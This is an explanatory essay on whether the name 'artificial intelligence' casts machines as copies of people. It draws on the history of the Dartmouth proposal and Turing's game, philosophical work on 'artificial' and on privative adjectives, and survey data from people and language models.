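# Does the name "artificial intelligence" cast machines as copies of people? The evidence, and the case for other names

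## What the dispute over the name is about

"Artificial intelligence" is the common name for a field of research and for the computer systems it produces. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the phrase in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Some critics object to "intelligence" because they think the machines do not deserve the word, while others object to "artificial" because to them it makes the machines sound like imitations of something better.

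The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the phrase has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces or write text, and she says the shared name creates the impression of one machine that can learn anything. She also considers "intelligence" ill defined, even for people. *Why Artificial Intelligence Isn't Intelligent* (Mims, 2021) quotes a milder complaint from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that people who hear the name think of what is easy and hard for themselves and expect the same of the software.

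President Donald Trump is among those who object to the word "artificial". In September 2026 he ordered United States agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that he said in December, "It's not artificial, it's super". Dekeyser and Whitehead, in *What is artificial about artificial intelligence?*, also want to drop the adjective, but for a different reason. They accept that it simply means "made by humans", but they object that it separates people too sharply from technology, when human thinking has always relied on writing, libraries and other tools. A few critics reject both words. Sanguinetti, in *Why the Term 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Misleading*, cites the scholar Kate Crawford, who considers the technology neither intelligent nor artificial, since it consists of natural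 resources, fuel and human labour.

Much of the recent argument is about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along links, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Engineers feed it enormous amounts of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and have it predict each next token. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. To write, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Bender describes such systems as modelling the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputting likely next words, which fits this stage well. Further training then changes which words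 are likely. People rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust the weights again. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) explain in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that, for reasoning models, developers usually add worked examples of step-by-step solutions and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the weights shift towards whatever produced correct ones. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when they can write more. Many also run inside programs that let them search the web or operate other software, and people then call them agents.

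### Four claims inside one complaint

Someone who objects to the name "artificial intelligence" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The *imitation claim* holds that the words "artificial intelligence" present machines as copies or fakes of human intelligence. Both camps make it. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026) calls the name unfortunate because it promised a simulation of human thought that, in the commentary's view, nobody has delivered. Those who want a more respectful name dislike the suggestion that a simulation is all there could be. The claim is about meaning. "Artificial" can mean "made by people" or "sham", so the claim depends on how English speakers understand the word before "intelligence". The founders' documents are relevant because they show what McCarthy and his colleagues had in mind,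 but listeners seventy years later may understand the name differently. Whether the machines copy human thinking is a separate question that only study of the machines can answer. Sanguinetti compares the name to calling aeroplanes "artificial birds", which would make it easier to misunderstand how they fly. That objection depends on facts about wings and engines, which are not part of what the words mean.

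Other critics worry less about the words "artificial intelligence" than about related phrases such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They say these phrases make people the standard. The practice of defining or measuring machine intelligence by what people can do is the *human yardstick*, and evidence of it would come from definitions and tests. Bender asks whether a system counts as AI if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it does anything people can do. Both options use people as the measure, but that alone does not make the yardstick a bad one. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays as well as its radiologists do has good reason to compare the two. The objection is stronger where a machine's abilities have no close human counterpart, or where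 a machine is marked down for reaching a good result by an unfamiliar method.

Another claim is that such wording changes how people think and act. This is a claim about cause and effect, so the best evidence is an experiment that gives two groups the same facts about the same system, changes only the name, and compares their judgements. Any difference is a *framing effect*. Much of the support offered for the claim is weaker than that. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, write that even the name "artificial intelligence" can invite comparisons with biological cognition. That is plausible, but they cite no experiment for it. Scott's remark is the impression of an experienced engineer. According to *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), human-like framing extends from researchers' concepts to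 users' expectations. Counting human-like phrases in scientific papers can show how common the framing is, but not how it affects readers.

The last claim is that a better vocabulary exists. This claim requires a comparison, because a name with serious faults may still be the best available. Any alternative has to go through the same tests, and the public has to understand it and be willing to use it. Dekeyser and Whitehead consider returning to "machine intelligence", an older phrase of Alan Turing's, but find that it separates people from technology in much the same way. They settle on "augmented intelligence", while conceding that specialists already use that phrase for something else. Similarly, researchers who dislike "hallucination" for a language model's false statements have suggested "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", but Freire and colleagues point out that each of these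 introduces its own metaphor.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If English speakers take "artificial" to mean only "made by people", the imitation claim is false, but an experiment might still find that people trust advice less when the word is attached to it. Measuring machines against people could also continue to distort research, through the choice of tests, even if experiments found that the name has no effect on anyone.

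### Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a non-human thing that may lack them. A driver who says the car is sulking does this, usually as a joke, but people also do it without meaning to. Freire and colleagues recount a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which viewers watched triangles and circles move about and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Language is an even stronger trigger. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that followed a few simple rules, many of which turned the user's statements back into questions. He expected anyone who knew the rules to see that the program did not understand them. Bender relates that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her private conversations with it.

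Anthropocentrism means treating the human case as the standard, and so missing or discounting abilities that take another form. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) suggests that someone who thinks of navigation as a matter of eyesight may suppose that only animals that navigate by sight can have a mental map, and so overlook bats and dolphins, which might build theirs from echoes. The bias can also affect the design of a test. Researchers have compared human subjects who sat in a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers from behind Plexiglas, and then attributed the difference in scores to species.

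Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mismatch with language models. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

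The same person can make both errors, even though they pull in opposite directions, because both come from using human beings as the template. A user might take a chatbot's apology for real remorse, then see it fail a puzzle with a scrambled alphabet and decide that it cannot reason at all. People who apologize often feel regret, and an adult who cannot keep track of positions in a short list probably has wider problems, but neither inference is safe for a machine. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models, which had done well at letter analogies with the ordinary alphabet, did worse when it was scrambled, and they took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered in 2024 that the scrambled version also requires counting, which the models of the time did badly without tools. Which side was right depends on how the models do when the counting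 is separated from the analogy, not on whether a judgment is called "anthropocentric."

For the same reason, neither word is a fair criticism in every case. Millière and Rathkopf include "without justification" in their definitions of both biases, so a critic has to know something about the system before alleging either one. It is correct to say that a program remembers a conversation if it stores the conversation and draws on it later. Buckner also allows that a human standard may be unavoidable for traits that only humans have, probably including grammar. Ivey Business Journal's *Why it's Time to Retire the Term "Artificial Intelligence"*, which itself argues against the name, notes that students of animal behaviour were long warned against anthropomorphism but now weigh that warning against the opposite error of playing down what humans and other animals share.

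### Labels and descriptions

Starfish are not fish. They have no gills, scales or fins, as the US ocean agency NOAA explains in *Are starfish really fish?*, and they pump sea water through their bodies in place of blood. The name is false as a description, but it works as a label because anyone who hears "starfish" thinks of the right animal.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill explained in *Of Names* how a name can be a pure label. The English town of Dartmouth stands at the mouth of the river Dart, but if an earthquake moved the river, nobody would have to rename the town. By contrast, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill held that a general name such as "fish" carries certain attributes and applies to whatever has them. Schwartz describes how Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam departed from Mill in the 1970s by arguing that even some general words, such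 as "gold" and "tiger", work much as proper names do. If they are right, people can be quite wrong about tigers and still be talking about tigers.

"Artificial intelligence" works partly as a label and partly as a description. Most people know roughly which products it covers, but it consists of two everyday words that still carry their ordinary meanings. Its defenders disagree about which way to take it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, defends it as a label that is widely understood and good enough. He would use "AGI" for the all-knowing machines of science fiction, so that one can tell a newcomer that ChatGPT is not that. Days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) apologised for having been rude to people who argue that AI is not intelligent, and said he had been attacking a straw man.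 An essay on the website Rorotoko (2026) defends the name as an exact description, because AI is intelligence that people have made and that does not arise in nature. Proof that no machine is intelligent would therefore refute the essay but not Willison's argument.

The label defence is weakest for newcomers, who do not yet know the label and have only the words to go on. Marine scientists apparently think this matters, since they are trying to replace "starfish" with "sea star", a change that National Geographic's *Starfish* calls a "difficult task". Speakers may also benefit when a term keeps both a narrow technical definition and a broad human-like association. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), call this strategic polysemy. Their examples include "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent".

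### Sentience and moral status

Some people who want a new name have a moral worry that rests on two further ideas, sentience and moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog with a thorn in its paw is in pain, but a smoke alarm, as far as anyone has reason to believe, feels nothing when it reacts to smoke. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while breaking a window wrongs the window's owner. Sentience is the most familiar basis for moral status, because a being that can suffer has a stake in how others treat it.

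Intelligence is different from either. Psychologists divide the minds that people perceive in things into agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers pain, pleasure and hunger, according to Freire and colleagues. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. These are correlations, so they cannot show whether participants' beliefs about ChatGPT came before their willingness to take its advice.

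Whether any present machine is sentient remains unsettled. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody can currently answer the question directly because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, even for humans. Most experts lean towards "no" for existing systems. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The public is readier to believe it. In a survey that Comșa cites, around a fifth of American adults judged that sentient AI already existed. Asking a chatbot doesn't help much, whether it answers yes or no, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people's reports of their feelings, and developers then usually steer how the models talk about their own consciousness.

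With so little evidence about whether machines can feel, a name might sway people's answer before they have looked into the question. A listener who takes "artificial" to mean "sham" may hear "artificial suffering" as pretended suffering and see nothing to investigate. "Intelligence" could have the opposite effect, since the intelligent beings that people know best, humans and animals, also feel. A society that gets the answer wrong might ignore machines that suffer, or direct its concern to products that only talk as though they do.

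## What the founders' documents show about the choice of name

Seven years before McCarthy wrote of "artificial intelligence", the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948) suggested that engineers should train a machine much as adults train a child, starting with a system with almost no built-in knowledge and letting experience change it. The report was first published twenty years later, in a volume called *Cybernetics: Key Papers*, and again the following year in one called *Machine Intelligence*, so the same text has appeared under two of the names that competed with McCarthy's.

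### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a game. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man. Most people now know the game in a simpler form, the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

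The players type their answers so that looks and voices don't affect the game. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. The interrogator may ask about anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. An interrogator would soon identify a machine that always answered instantly and correctly. Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough for an average interrogator to have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

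The game therefore rewards literal imitation. But Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to count as thinking yet is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not worry anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing the game would therefore prove little, even though playing it well would be good evidence of thinking. McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, likewise calls the test one-sided, because an intelligent machine might not know enough about people to impersonate one. Turing also did not care how the machine arrived at its answers, and wanted to admit even machines whose builders could not explain how they worked. He proposed imitation as a way to test a machine and did not offer it as an account of what machine thinking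 is.

### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy planned the Dartmouth workshop with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten men for two months. They based the project on the conjecture that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve.

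The four men seem to have used "simulate" to mean carrying out a process by other means, rather than pretending to, as the word can suggest in "simulated leather". They begin the first item on their list of problems by observing that if a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine. A computer that simulates an adding machine really does add. Turing had argued in 1950 that one digital computer, with enough storage and a suitable program, could mimic any machine that moves by steps from one definite state to another, so engineers need not build a new machine for each new task. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking is like addition in this respect. John Searle later objected that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The founders may have been wrong about thinking, even though they were not proposing to build a fake.

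The word "artificial" also appears in McCarthy's own research plan within the proposal, where he hoped to construct an "artificial language" that a computer could use for problems requiring conjecture and self-reference. He took English as a model in one respect, wanting whatever is short in English to be short in the new language too. An artificial language such as Esperanto is still a language. McCarthy probably meant "artificial" in the same way in the proposal's title, although he did not say so there.

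Even so, the proposers often had people in mind. They mention the higher functions of the human brain, speculate that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and ask how a set of hypothetical neurons could form concepts. Other items on their list, such as measuring the size of a calculation or getting a machine to improve itself, do not refer to people.

Their individual plans vary in the same way. Shannon wanted to develop models of the brain together with models of its surroundings, starting with very simple ones. Minsky described a machine that would build an internal model of its environment and try out solutions in it before acting, and he thought its behaviour would look rather "imaginative". Rochester wanted a machine capable of originality. He thought researchers could either find out how the brain produces originality and copy that, or choose a class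 of real problems that require originality and try to write a program that solves them. He expected either approach to succeed eventually. He had mostly tried to copy the brain, but his simulations of nerve cells had not produced a way of solving such problems, and he planned to try writing a program next.

McCarthy and colleagues did not define intelligence in their proposal, which *AI Magazine* reprinted in 2006, but many accounts add a definition that came later. It comes from *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (McCarthy, 1956), a mailing list that McCarthy circulated after the summer and that the Computer History Museum catalogues as a separate memorandum. McCarthy described the problem there as getting a machine to act in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial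 Intelligence, 1956* (Solomonoff) quotes this sentence alongside the proposal, but notes that it is missing from the copy belonging to Ray Solomonoff, one of the three men who stayed all summer.

This definition uses human behavior as the standard, but it does not require imitation. A program that played chess at a high level would meet it, even by checking millions of positions that no player would consider, because we would call a person who played that well intelligent. McCarthy introduced the definition with the words "For the present purpose", as if he expected to replace it, though he never quite did. In 2007 he described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and said that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying degrees. But he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition that did not rely on human intelligence,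 because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent.

### The rival names

McCarthy's title did not settle what to call the field. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* quotes a history that describes Dartmouth as a naming party where not everyone welcomed the name.

The best-established alternative was "cybernetics", which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had introduced in 1948 as a name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took it from the Greek word for a helmsman. Cybernetics emphasized feedback, and the philosopher David Gunkel, who wants the name to return, gives the usual example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature without any concept of temperature. "Automata studies" emphasized the mathematics of abstract machines, and Shannon and McCarthy were already collecting papers for a book with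 that title. "Machine intelligence", which became common in Britain, kept the ambitious word "intelligence" and specified only that machines would have it.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, called their work "complex information processing". The phrase mentions neither people nor machines, but it accompanied a strong theory of human thinking. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, wrote in 1963 that researchers in the field believed human thinking was entirely information processing and that digital computers could do all of it. Bender quotes this as an example of how researchers came to describe the mind in terms of computers.

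"Artificial intelligence" was also less extravagant than some of the language already in use. In the 1940s John von Neumann described the parts of a computer as "neurons" and "organs" and its store as "memory"; only "memory" no longer sounds strange. Edmund Berkeley's popular 1949 book was called *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think*. Berkeley counted a home-made device with two light bulbs and some relays as a thinking machine, because it handled information and could control the order of its own operations. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh therefore sees the beginning of AI as something of a retreat. Berkeley had applied the word "thinking" to computers in general, but AI's founders reserved it for activities that were hard to program, such as learning, using language and forming concepts.

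### Why McCarthy chose the name

McCarthy explained his choice several times, but only decades later. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) he recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title for their book on automata, which ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. When he named the summer project, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody has found an earlier use that he could have had in mind.

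McCarthy gave another reason in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays edited by Brian Bloomfield. He had wanted to escape association with cybernetics because its focus on analog feedback (feedback through continuously varying signals) seemed misguided to him. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Solomonoff adds that McCarthy chose the phrase partly for its neutrality, because it didn't commit anyone to automata theory or feedback.

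None of these reasons involves copying people. They are recollections, though, and McCarthy warned in 1987 that he had not looked at any documents. He remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the proposal's budget was $13,500. The error is small, and the proposal confirms that he and Shannon were editing a book on automata at the time. But it does not explain the name, so there is nothing from 1955 to check his motives against.

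Bender is less generous. She calls the phrase a marketing term even in its first use, one that grouped diverse problems, appealed to the funder and kept Wiener's work at a distance. McCarthy's own account supports her claim about Wiener, and the problems were certainly diverse. Haigh similarly writes that AI began as a "brand" that researchers at a few elite institutions used to attach their work to lofty goals and win support for it. There is less evidence that McCarthy chose the words to please this funder. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, doubted that it would fund such a visionary project, and by McCarthy's account it paid only half of what he had asked for. A modest title might have been safer. A name can also be good publicity and still describe what its users are trying to do. McCarthy thought that the field eventually accepted the name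 because it expressed the long-term goal.

Bender also sees in the Dartmouth conjecture what Iris van Rooij and colleagues call "makeism", the belief that one can rebuild human cognition on a computer and thereby explain it. The conjecture does express confidence that machines can reproduce every feature of intelligence, but not that doing so would explain people. That aim is easier to find in Rochester's plan, since he was using a computer to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts.

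Gunkel argues from McCarthy's remark about Wiener that if the choice of name was partly political, later researchers are free to reverse it. He would go back to "cybernetics", so that people could discuss how a system makes decisions without first settling whether it thinks or feels. He also considers the older name less centred on human beings, whereas the Dartmouth goals, such as using language and solving problems reserved for humans, encouraged people to define AI as the simulation of human intelligence.

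Wiener's definition supports him because it covered animals and machines together, but the history of the movement is less helpful. Haigh reports that the relation between brains and computers was central to the cybernetics conferences of 1946 to 1953, and that British cyberneticists were particularly likely to call simple learning devices "brains". According to Solomonoff, Wiener himself believed that thinking machines would be humanoid. The change of name also did not keep Wiener's ideas out of the field permanently. The computer scientist Michael Jordan, in a 2018 essay quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, observed that Wiener's agenda, with its ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control, had come to dominate under McCarthy's terminology.

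### Copying people or achieving goals

McCarthy denied that he and most of his colleagues had set out to imitate people. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* he wrote that they had not considered human behaviour "except as a clue to possible effective ways of doing tasks", and that only Newell and Simon had studied it. In 2007 he wrote that AI is sometimes about simulating human intelligence, "but not always or even usually." He explained that most researchers study the problems the world presents, and are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people or that need far more computation than people can do.

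The proposal only partly supports McCarthy's account. His own plan and Minsky's fit his description, but Rochester had spent most of his time working on the brain, and Shannon proposed to model the brain. McCarthy's denial was also about methods. He still said that the field aimed at human-level intelligence, by which he meant programs that could solve problems and achieve goals as well as people can. That aim is close to later definitions of AGI.

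Newell and Simon did try to model human thinking. Their program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems by searching a tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to discard unpromising branches. They believed such techniques would help explain how people reason. Yet they kept the phrase "complex information processing" for years, while McCarthy, who was much less interested in human psychology, campaigned for "artificial intelligence". The names alone would probably mislead a reader about which of them was modelling people.

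In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook since 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether success means resembling people or being rational. Being rational roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

| | Like a person | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Modelling how people think, as Newell and Simon did | Drawing correct conclusions, usually by formal logic |
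| **Acting** | Passing for a person, as in Turing's game | Choosing the actions that best achieve a goal |

Only the aims under "like a person" involve imitation. McCarthy belongs under "rationally", because he wanted programs to use logic to work out how to reach their goals. Russell and Norvig favour rational action, and note that aeronautical engineers do not define their goal as building machines that fly so like pigeons that they could fool them.

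Much of the later work also used methods unlike human thinking. Haigh describes theorem provers that far surpassed the Logic Theorist with techniques nobody claimed were like human reasoning, and chess programs that beat grandmasters by methods alien to any human mind. Researchers still used people as a reference point, but mainly to choose tasks. Simon held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll, and researchers looked for things that people did well and computers did badly. As a result, a task tended to stop counting as AI once conventional programs could do it.

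The founders' intentions do not determine how other people understand the name. The *Preface to the Issue, "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1988, argues that the name implied a machine might soon "replicate the intelligence of a human brain", and that there would have been less exaggeration without it. McCarthy rejected that account of the field, but few people who meet the phrase have read McCarthy. Even Simon, who had been at Dartmouth, later complained that the word "artificial" sounded disparaging, and the philosopher John Haugeland looked for another adjective.

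Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by taking a Gallup poll on how people use the word "think". He predicted, though, that by the end of the twentieth century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. A poll may be a poor way to find out whether machines think, but it is a much better way to find out whether English speakers take "artificial intelligence" to mean a copy of their own intelligence.

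## What "artificial" does to the word it modifies

In 1988 the philosopher Robert Sokolowski compared artificial flowers with artificial light. People make both, but the flowers are only paper, while the light really is light and you can read by it. "Artificial" can therefore mean either that a thing merely looks like what the noun names, or that it is what the noun names and people made it. Sokolowski found both senses in a car. It really moves, because people built it to, but its "wood" panelling is plastic.

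Sokolowski thought that critics of the field heard "artificial intelligence" in the first sense, as an illusion of thinking, and that its supporters heard it in the second, as real thinking by a machine. We can see that a lamp lights a room, but thinking is harder to observe, and even a person who talks sensibly may be reciting by rote. Sokolowski leaned towards the comparison with light. Writing had already let thought exist outside the head, since people can follow a page of instructions after its author has left the room. He argued that if AI transformed writing, it could be a genuine substitute for some forms of thought.

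In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) asked readers to forget the bad reputation of the word "artificial". His dictionary listed "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" as synonyms, and "honest" and "truthful" as opposites. He wanted the word to mean only man-made as opposed to natural. In that sense a farm is artificial, and so are corn and cattle, which owe their present form to human breeding. Simon allowed that artificial things may imitate the look of natural ones while lacking their reality, but he did not make this a requirement. His own group had preferred phrases such as "simulation of cognitive processes". He admitted that "simulate" was no better, because its dictionary definition used words like "counterfeit" and "pretend".

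Simon also noted that people sometimes distinguish "artificial" from "synthetic". Glass coloured to look like sapphire is an artificial sapphire, while a man-made stone with the same chemistry as the natural one is a synthetic sapphire. Haugeland drew the same distinction between imitation and synthetic diamonds in his 1985 book on AI. He preferred "synthetic intelligence" because only the synthetic diamond is a diamond. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, agrees that "synthetic" is more accurate, but prefers "computational" because the field studies whatever part of intelligence a computer program can carry out.

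Gems are an easy case, however, because chemists know what sapphire is made of and can test a stone. Intelligence has no comparable formula. A synthetic sapphire also has exactly the same chemistry as a natural one, which is a stronger kind of copying than most AI researchers have aimed for.

### Fake watches and stone lions

Linguists can classify an adjective by asking whether the thing it describes still belongs to the noun's category. A yellow flower is still a flower, so "yellow" is *subsective*, while a counterfeit banknote is not a banknote, so "counterfeit" is *privative*. Traditional lists of privative adjectives include "fake", "false" and usually "artificial". If those lists were reliable, artificial intelligence would not be intelligence, and the imitation claim would be true by definition.

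But the lists aren't reliable. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, point out that a counterfeit dollar bill is typically not a dollar bill, but a fake watch typically is a watch. A dollar bill has to come from the right issuer, whereas a watch mainly has to tell the time, whoever made it. Supposedly harmless adjectives can also be privative. Homemade soup is soup, but a homemade cat is probably a stuffed toy. Ross (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, gives the example of a stone lion, which is not a living lion, even though "stone" normally just names a material. She concludes that no particular class of adjectives causes the effect.

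Whether a fake thing still counts as the real thing also depends on the situation. A fake crowd of paid actors may still be a crowd, but a fake crowd of painted dummies probably isn't. Ross and her colleagues tested this with pairs of short stories. In one story, a band claims tax losses for a concert that never took place. In another, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a band, which plays to an appreciative audience. People who read stories like the first tended to deny that the fake concert was a concert, while people who read stories like the second tended to accept that it was.

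Linguists explain this flexibility in different ways. Del Pinal (2015) argues in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality* that a noun's meaning has two kinds of component, only one of which determines what the noun applies to. For "gun", that component might be having been built to shoot, while the other might include what guns usually look like. A fake gun then looks like a gun but can't shoot.

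Barbara Partee instead argued that no adjective is truly privative. The traditional view is that the set of guns and the set of fake guns do not overlap. But people ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which would be a strange question if the word "gun" already excluded fakes. According to *Partee (2010): Privative Adjectives*, a summary of her argument, she proposed that "fake" makes listeners stretch the noun to cover a larger set, gun*, which contains both guns and fake guns:

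gun* = gun ∪ fake gun, so that fake gun ⊆ gun*

"Fake" is then subsective, but only within the stretched category. If "artificial" works the same way, people can call artificial intelligence a kind of intelligence without having decided whether it is intelligence in the ordinary sense.

### What each noun requires

On any of these accounts, we have to ask what the noun requires and whether the manufactured thing has it.

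A flower is the part of a plant that produces seeds. A silk rose has the right shape and colour, but it was never part of a plant and can't produce seeds, so it is not a flower. Partee's stretching would explain why someone who owns silk roses can still say "put the flowers in the hall" without misleading anyone.

In astronomy, a satellite is a body that orbits a larger one. Sputnik fit that definition in 1957 as fully as the Moon does, and nobody regarded it as a fake moon. Artificial satellites have since become so familiar that "satellite" by itself usually means a machine, and astronomers say "natural satellite" when they mean moons.

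An artificial sweetener such as aspartame is still a sweetener, because a sweetener only has to make food sweet, and aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sugar by weight. But if we call it "artificial sugar", we describe it as a substitute, because sugars are a particular family of chemicals and aspartame is not one of them. The adjective is the same in both phrases, so the difference comes from the noun.

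Whether an artificial heart is a real heart depends on whether "heart" refers to a job or to an organ. A surgeon has good reason to call a mechanical heart a heart because it pumps blood around the body, but an anatomist who means a muscle made of living cells would disagree. Even if it is a real heart in the surgeon's sense, it can still be second best, since many patients receive one only to keep them alive until a transplant is available.

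An artificial leg supports its owner's weight and lets them walk, but it has no feeling. Ross and her colleagues used a language model, Llama 3, to write short stories about a "fake leg" and then to judge whether the leg in each story was still a leg. In one story, a young amputee learns to run on a leg that the hospital made for her, and the model's answer was "Probably yes". In another, a nineteenth-century leg of wood and leather stands in a museum, and the answer was "Probably not". Many people would probably agree, because only the amputee's leg is in use, although both were made for walking.

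People disagree about what intelligence requires. By McCarthy's 2007 definition, a machine that achieves difficult goals is intelligent, and "artificial" only describes its origin, as in "artificial satellite". Rapaport similarly argues that a program that composes in the style of Bach is writing music, not merely simulating the process, even if the music is bad or not much like Bach's.

Others require more before they call a machine intelligent. Sokolowski thought that only someone who had been deceived would credit a pocket calculator with intelligence of its own, because it displays the intelligence of its designers. If intelligence also requires understanding or consciousness, it is uncertain whether any machine has it. Haugeland, in a passage McCarthy quoted in his *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), suspected that "human chauvinism" was built into the concept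 of intelligence, and that without this prejudice we would not know what we were talking about. If he was right, machines count as intelligent only to the extent that they resemble us. But this would be due to the word "intelligence", so replacing "artificial" with another adjective would not change it.

### How people rate the phrase

Ross and her colleagues have data on what English speakers think from an earlier study, in which they combined 102 nouns with twelve adjectives and discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 798 pairs. Six of the adjectives, such as "useful" and "homemade", were usually subsective. The other six, including "fake", "counterfeit" and "artificial", were usually privative. Twelve people rated each pair by answering a question such as "Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?" on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes".

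The typical answer for artificial intelligence was "Probably yes". If most participants had understood "artificial" as "sham", they should have answered no. This is evidence against the simplest form of the imitation claim, although a dozen people are a small sample.

The reason they answered "probably" rather than "definitely" is less clear. Some participants may have thought "artificial" suggested something slightly fake. Others may have understood it as "made by people" and doubted that the machines of the time were intelligent. The question may also have encouraged doubt, since asking whether something is "still" intelligence suggests it might not be. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking other people about "machine intelligence". If they also answered "Probably yes", the doubt would be about machines and have little to do with the word "artificial".

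The participants also rated "fake intelligence". People disagree much more about "fake" than about words like "useful", and their answers for many nouns range from a firm yes to a firm no. "Fake intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" also have different uses. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, had a human player hidden inside. We could call the Turk fake artificial intelligence and a modern chess program real artificial intelligence. That would make little sense if "artificial" already meant "fake".

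Ross and her colleagues put the same questions to language models from about 2023 and 2024, including several versions of Llama. They calculated the probability each model gave each of the five answers and counted the most probable one as its reply. Most of the models answered "Definitely yes" for artificial intelligence. This need not reflect a bias in favor of AI, because Llama 3 70B, whose ratings were closest to people's overall, also gave "Definitely yes" too often for the other usually privative adjectives and seldom answered "Unsure" about anything. Even this model came reasonably close to the spread of human answers for only about three quarters of the pairs.

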